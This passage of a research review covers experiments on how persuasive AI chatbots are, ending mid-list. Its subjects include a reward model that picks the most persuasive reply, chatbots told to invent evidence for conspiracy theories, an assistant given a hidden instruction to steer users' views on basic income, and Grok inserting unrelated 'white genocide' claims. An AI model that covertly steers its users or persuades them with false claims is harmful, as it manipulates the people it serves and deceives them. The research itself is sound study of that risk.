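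Speech might change the result more than any of this. People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds a debater spent typing 54 words, they could have said about 240. An AI with a voice wouldn't gain similarly, because people can't follow speech much faster than that. Speaking would remove most of the AI's advantage in word count, and human persuaders could also use their voices and faces. Canvassers, who are used to talking to people, might benefit most. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening over video didn't make conversations more persuasive. Their own experiments used only text, so they can't determine how much speech would matter.

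The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a friend or a doctor can persuade someone when no stranger could. The AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. But the participants had no history with the AI either, and nobody has compared a friend with an assistant that someone has used every day for a year.

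Other skilled persuaders might do better than debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues mention experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, but did not test any of them as a group. A good salesperson has spent years learning what persuades individual customers, whereas debaters spend much of their careers trying to impress judges.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in earlier research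 on political action.

A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more on average.

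Participants rated Claude as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to, and better at arguing than the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The ratings are still evidence against the idea that warmth gives people an obvious advantage over a machine, at least in text.

The stakes were very small, since people were asked to give up only some of a £1 bonus. In its years of working for Save the Children, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 from each. The canvassers' experience may count for more when they ask strangers for that much of their own money, because people then have a real reason to hesitate. The experiment also matched the best model available with whichever canvassers the firm could supply, not with its most successful ones. Even so, Claude did far better than the canvassers,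 who were working for a cause their firm knew well.

### Chatbots and campaign advertising

Political campaigns reach far more people through advertisements than through conversations with skilled persuaders, so advertising is another useful benchmark. Two studies of voters suggest that a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions more than a typical advertisement does, although neither study compared the two under equivalent conditions.

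Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates. In the United States, about 2,300 people rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted about six minutes. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him.

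*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the larger of these effects is roughly four times that of the average advertisement tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That would put the average advertisement at about one point, so the chatbot did much better than a form of persuasion that has little effect. David Rand, who co-wrote the chatbot study, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

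The figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants and procedures, so some of the gap could come from those differences rather than from the chatbot. The people who talked with the chatbot also knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This might have put them on their guard, but they had also agreed to listen to it, which few people do for an advertisement.

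*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a Yale University study, made a more direct comparison. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people in total, tested seven models on two issues: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the first experiment, some people talked to a chatbot that argued for the lower fees, while others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for them. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The four models in that experiment raised it by 20.3 points on average, and each did better than the video.

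The result for the minimum wage is less certain. A technical fault meant that people who should have seen an advertisement against the increase saw a blank page, so Chen and colleagues added them to the control group. They then compared the chatbots with an advertisement from an earlier study, which had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants reduced that figure to 5.9. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, so they lead by 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

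Even in the comparison on college fees, the chatbots and the video differed in several ways. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, which would take two or three minutes to read, and participants also had to write replies. The video lasted a minute at most, and viewers only had to watch. A longer or better video might have done as well as the chatbots. The experiment shows that a conversation was more persuasive than one short video, but not how much of the difference came from the conversation partner being an AI.

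Newer models may be part of the explanation. An earlier study by a group that included the same three researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements. That study was one of the seven in the meta-analysis and supplied almost half of the participants. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI has since overtaken advertising. The two studies used similar methods, which makes this conclusion more plausible.

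The second Yale experiment, in November 2025, left out advertisements and compared four models, three of them newer than those in the first experiment. Each model argued against whatever the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of participants who agreed with it by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but an older Claude model also came first on both issues in the earlier experiment. Differences this large would matter to a campaign choosing a model.

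In both the Yale and the American voter experiments, chatbots had larger effects when they argued for the Democratic side. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models might argue that side better, that conservative participants might be easier to persuade, or that the result might come from the people who sign up for online studies or from the two issues chosen. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because people who disagree with a policy at the start differ in many ways from those who agree with it.

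*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the earlier study's estimate that chatbots cost between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the study also found that traditional methods were easier to use on a large scale. A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked to see it, whereas a chatbot can persuade only those who stay and talk to it.

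## What makes AI persuasive, and does it need the truth?

A chatbot's persuasiveness could come from the size of the model, its training, its instructions, what it knows about the listener, or the facts it presents. Hackenburg and colleagues compared all of these in a study of 19 models, published in *Science* in 2025. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that argued for a set position. Many took part in more than one of the three experiments, so the total of 76,977 participants includes only 42,357 different people. The researchers also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

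### Training matters more than size

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%, both in relative terms. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models given the best instruction moved them by 10.6 points, which is 27% more.

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Across all the models, training with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in different ways, size did not predict persuasiveness well. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both of those are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat an earlier version of GPT-4o by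 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add.

The best of the eight instructions told the model to give plenty of facts and evidence. But in their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. Two of the other instructions, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than the plain instruction. Both come from research on how people persuade each other, and they may suit people better than chatbots.

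### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The most successful training method used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well a reply would work. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. In new conversations, the software then repeated the same steps at every turn:

1. The participant sends a message.
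2. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model predicts how persuasive each reply would be.
4. The software sends the reply with the highest prediction and discards the rest.

Suppose a participant opposes a bus lane because it would slow down deliveries. One possible reply cites a city where deliveries got faster, another discusses air pollution, and a third asks which deliveries the participant is worried about. If the reward model predicts final agreement of 52, 47 and 45 for these replies, in that order, the participant sees only the first because its predicted agreement is highest.

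This method works only if the possible replies differ. If the effects of 12 replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, always choosing the best one would add about 1.6 points. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, it would add only 0.4. In the experiments, the reward model added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only 0.6 to that of commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar to leave much choice.

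With the reward model, a small open model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could therefore build a very persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need similar data and a capable model to act as judge.

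The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which here meant training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with it. They trained a small open model in three stages:

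- They first trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to be persuasive.
- They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments.
- Finally, they used preference optimisation, which showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed more minds.

In all, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Each text was either neutral information or written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages. After training on persuasive arguments, the model's texts changed opinions by an average of 0.30 standard deviations more than at the conspiracy stage. Preference optimisation had no detectable further effect, perhaps because its pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the stage before.

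This is weaker evidence than the study of 19 models. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister their experiment and tested single texts rather than conversations. They found GPT-4 no more persuasive than the neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which similar models changed opinions. A model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites may also have had more room to improve than the models Hackenburg and colleagues started with.

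### Many facts in little time

The study of debaters tested whether the AI systems won because they wrote so much so quickly. Throughput is the rate at which a persuader produces written content, and Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the AI's throughput to that of a debater. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and told the AI to keep its messages short. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

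Next target = (debaters' average − share of conversations completed × AI's average so far) ÷ share of conversations remaining

For example, suppose the debaters average 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is (54 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 50 words. By the end of the experiment, the AI's messages averaged 55 words.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (the confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's). Conversations lasted about as many turns as before, but the AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims in each, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable the chat was and how well the AI understood them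 fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders from their first two experiments. The average number of claims in a group's conversations accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of words did. After the researchers adjusted for claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance.

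### Do the claims themselves persuade?

A close correlation across 13 groups doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. The groups differed in other ways, such as how fast they wrote, how well they organised an argument and how much they had prepared. Persuaders who know a subject well might cite more facts, but persuade people because they explain those facts better.

The experiment that slowed down the AI was randomised, so it shows that throughput matters. But it changed the replies' speed, length and number of claims at once, so it can't show which made the difference. For example, long, fast replies may leave people less time to think of objections. A better test would vary the number of claims while keeping speed and length the same.

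The debaters' results also suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Even after coaching, the debaters averaged fewer than five claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' individual claims were more persuasive, or something other than claims helped them persuade people.

If more claims do cause more persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations of how:

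- **Each claim adds a little.** Someone who hears five good reasons for a policy has more grounds to support it than someone who hears two.
- **One claim happens to fit.** A parent might ignore nine facts about a new road and change their mind because of the tenth, about safety near schools. The more claims there are, the more likely one of them is to matter to the listener.
- **The number itself impresses people.** Someone may assume that a case with so many facts behind it must be strong, without weighing any of them.

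The explanations have different implications for people's agency. In the first two, people respond to reasons, although the reasons may be false. In the third, they use a mental shortcut that would make a bad case equally persuasive. Even someone who wanted to check every claim would struggle to keep up, since 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is more than two a minute.

### Knowing the listener adds little

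Many people expect AI to be persuasive because it can tailor an argument to each person, and early results supported this. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages that weren't tailored. The debates between GPT-4 and human opponents also seemed to show a large benefit from tailoring, until the researchers corrected their analysis.

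The study of 19 models tested personalisation in three ways. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons. They trained others on conversations that included personal details such as age, education and party. They also gave these details to the reward model that chose the replies. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method in any experiment added more than 1 point.

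Tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same message, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute this assumption. The small gain from tailoring suggests that most people find much the same arguments convincing. It is also weak evidence against the idea that making many claims works because one of them happens to be right for the listener. If that were so, a model that knew the listener should have been able to pick that claim. But age and party may be a poor guide to which argument will matter to someone.

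The comparison also leaves out some kinds of personalisation. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what the person writes. An assistant that stored thousands of conversations might have a record of which arguments had changed its user's mind.

### People argue back less

People can resist persuasion in a conversation by arguing back. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and S. Jung ran experiments on whether people argue back less with an AI. In the experiments, described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who argued against their view. The partner was always a language model, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person.

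People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used words such as "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino suggests that arguing less made them easier to persuade, because people who argue back have to think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief.

People seem to hold back from arguing with AI because they see no point in it. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. When researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The AI also lost this advantage when participants read a single message and couldn't reply.

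In research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, people were more open to opposing views on policy when they thought the views came from AI (reported by Stanford, 2025).

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues found no such difference. They had a model argue with 955 people against their conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and it was about equally effective whether it was described as an AI or a human expert. The results may differ from Tomaino's because people are as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine, whereas Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to another participant. Evidence may also matter more when people judge a conspiracy theory than when they consider the best time to exercise.

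Believing that a partner is an AI probably doesn't explain most of the AI's lead over debaters, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. People are also sometimes wary of AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

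### More persuasive but less accurate

In the study of 19 models, most of the models' claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and 81% scored above 50. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use plenty of facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows the effect of other changes, in percentage points.

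| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Model told to invent facts, not just to use facts | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims didn't make the models more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but no detectable gain in persuasion. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of ones it knows well and starts getting them wrong. However, telling the model to invent facts lowered accuracy only slightly, so this was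 a weak test of how persuasive deliberate lying could be.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points. With this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Someone who wanted only to persuade could therefore spread a lot of false information without intending to.

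Listeners did little to prevent this. In the study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. Errors in the automated fact-checking could have weakened these links, but if people had been good at spotting false claims, the correlation between false claims and suspected lying should still have been stronger.

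### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a chatbot should be about as persuasive when it argues for a falsehood as when it argues for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Automated checks rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. In three of the experiments, they told the chatbot that it could invent evidence.

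The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either experiment. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model tried to promote the theory 97% of the time.

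The study had no control group, so the finding that truth had no advantage assumes that people's ratings wouldn't have drifted anyway. Earlier studies of this kind found almost no drift.

Large changes in belief were also more common when the chatbot argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promoting a theory tended to convince many people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

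In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more among people whose chatbot had promoted the conspiracy theory than among those whose chatbot had debunked it. The first group also rated their chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative. Across all four experiments, people who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more, whether toward the conspiracy theory or away from it, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

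### An instruction to tell the truth

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theories, less than half as much as before, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The researchers hadn't preregistered this experiment separately, but it repeated the second one with new instructions.

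The instruction worked partly by stopping the chatbot from trying to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it was without the instruction.

An AI that says only true things could still mislead people by selecting facts, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a chatbot might truthfully say that a government once kept a medical experiment secret, and let the user conclude that the government is hiding another one now.

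The fourth experiment compared four newer models that had their normal safeguards in place. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
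| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, so people believed it less afterward. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, even when someone instructs it to. Among the other three models, a higher rate of false claims didn't make a model more persuasive. The percentage of claims that were false was about half as high for Claude as for Grok or Gemini, but Claude raised belief by at least as much.

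### Undoing the damage

After the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told participants it might have given them false information. A new chatbot then read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

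So the false beliefs weren't hard to correct, at least within minutes of forming. But everyone in the experiment received an immediate correction that addressed the exact claims they had heard. Outside an experiment, someone who has been misled may never find out. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the rebuttals from the effect of learning that the first chatbot might have lied.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The three models that promoted the theories increased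 supportive posts by only 4 to 9 points, and no increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care before passing on something that may be false because being wrong in public can damage their reputation.

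## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a persuasive chatbot. In ordinary life nobody arranges the conversation, so a persuader has to get people onto the subject, change their minds, and hope the change lasts until it matters. When researchers hid a persuader inside an everyday assistant for eight weeks, its users' opinions barely changed.

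### Reaching people as well as persuading them

How much a persuader changes a whole population depends on two quantities:

Effect on the population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among its users, but only 1% of voters use it. Support across the electorate rises by 0.1 points. An advertisement that raises support by 0.5 points among its viewers and reaches 60% of voters adds 0.3 points, three times as much.

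Campaigns also care about cost:

Cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

If it costs $6 to get a voter into a conversation and 10 in every 100 change their minds, each person persuaded costs $60. If it costs 50 cents to show someone an advertisement and 1 in 200 viewers changes their mind, each person persuaded costs $100.

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and others built a framework on these ideas before their comparison of seven models. It produced the estimate mentioned earlier, that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. As Simon notes, these figures include the cost of reaching people, and a campaign has to find willing listeners whether a chatbot or a person talks to them. On this estimate, a chatbot cuts the cost per persuaded voter by about a quarter to a half, a useful saving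 but much less dramatic than its lead over human persuaders in conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each of them. A campaign may therefore gain more by reaching more people than by making its message more persuasive.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant, including web search and voice. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks the chatbot had no instructions about basic income, and participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly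 assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the user's view of basic income | Unrelated topic |
| One open conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against the user's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

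The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted.

Chances to bring up basic income were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people in the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. The share rose to 60% by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

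The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. A persuader with a different cause would have had fewer chances to raise it, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

The table compares each kind of persuasion with its control group. In the last row, the researchers treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a vote.

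| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Swing in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is small and barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The 1-point swing in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance, and surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week.

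### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

The most obvious explanation is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group. If it had no effect on them, its average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure. They counted only people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side on basic income, because it sometimes mentioned the topic without doing so. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations per person reached.

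Even this higher figure is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of covert persuasion overall, and scarce exposure explains a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about five to explain.

Timing probably explains some of this difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have read a remark about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is imprecise, and people who were discussing money that day may differ from the rest.

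The chatbot also said much less about basic income in the covert conversations. In a typical one, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. They were asides in a discussion of something else, such as a household budget, so the user didn't need to think about them or reply. The chatbot often conceded some benefits of basic income before arguing against it.

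It is a less likely explanation that the models were unable to persuade. The platform used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and when they argued openly about basic income in a separate test, both had large effects (0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively).

More frequent remarks might not have helped much. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for such remarks each person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Because the groups differed by only about one conversation per person, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dozens of persuasive conversations.

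Paying participants to keep using the chatbot made persuasion easier than it would normally be, as did the choice of basic income as a topic, since few Americans have firm views on it. Other parts of the design made persuasion harder: the researchers told the chatbot to show restraint, participants knew they might see persuasive material, and they had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand. The researchers also didn't try training a model to persuade or steering its web searches towards biased sources, both of which a company could do.

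### The risk of being noticed

A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Some noticed even the restrained version. People in the covert group agreed more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But during the eight weeks, they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages.

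People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them, but rated the covert version only 0.13 higher. A company that steers its users' opinions therefore has to accept a smaller effect if it wants to keep the steering hidden.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how a company could influence millions of people by changing a chatbot's instructions or training. An attempt this blunt might fail, because someone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa can tell that something is wrong. A subtler attempt might never have made the news, so the episode is poor evidence of how common such attempts are.

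### How long a change of mind lasts

Even a large effect may disappear before it would matter. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had discussed policy with AI systems, debaters, canvassers or members of the public, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, and about ten months earlier for most people. The table gives the effects in points on the 100-point agreement scale.

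| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. They had thought it might, because the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less time to think, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

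The effect on donations was also no longer detectable in the later test described above. People who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. This rules out anything close to Claude's original lead of 14.7 pence.

Two surveys months apart can't show when most of the fading happened, but the side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea. It compared a chatbot that praised social media with a balanced one, and much of the effect was gone within about a month. Opinions in the two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the nine days the experiment ran and by 0.10 three weeks later. The gap was between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks, and about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

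The fading of persuasive effects matters less to some persuaders than to others. A campaign needs a change of mind to last only until polling day, so it can hold its conversations in the final week. A company that wanted its customers to hold a view permanently would have to keep repeating the case, which an AI assistant they used every day could do. We don't know whether the effects of repeated full-length conversations would add up, and the covert experiment can't settle the question because its arguments were so brief. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first to see whether the covert effect lasted, but cancelled it because there was so little effect to follow.

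### From opinions to actions

A change of mind that fades can still have consequences if the person acts on it first. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. A chatbot tried to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

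In the first experiment, in September 2025, a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a neutral one. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The second experiment also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the increase doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive in six months.

In the first experiment, people also donated 8 pence more of a bonus payment (50p to £4) to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity. The researchers found that the results for signing matched or exceeded those of many earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, though those experiments differed widely.

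The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of any strategy. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much people felt they had learned correlated with changes in attitude but not with signing. The explanation that AI persuades by supplying large numbers of claims may therefore hold for opinions but not for actions.

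The signatures were real, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Participants were paid for their attention, and they saw the petition as soon as the conversation ended. The results also don't show that a chatbot could get people to do something harder than signing, such as changing their diet. Since all eight strategies worked fairly well, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting them into a conversation.

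### The sceptics' case

Tadepalli reasons that if AI can persuade people better than experts can, the effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He sees no such effects. His explanation, given in his essay's subtitle, is that AIs can win a debate, "but they can't make you listen". He adds that AI is hard to grade on tasks with no clear right answer, and that persuasion is a rare one where anyone can compare test results with real events. If strong results in persuasion experiments don't carry over to the real world, he argues, strong results on other such tasks might not either.

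Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses of persuasive AI as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that could persuade people to quit smoking would only work on smokers who wanted to discuss quitting.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, sorts persuasive ability into four tiers:

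1. An average person
2. An average professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales
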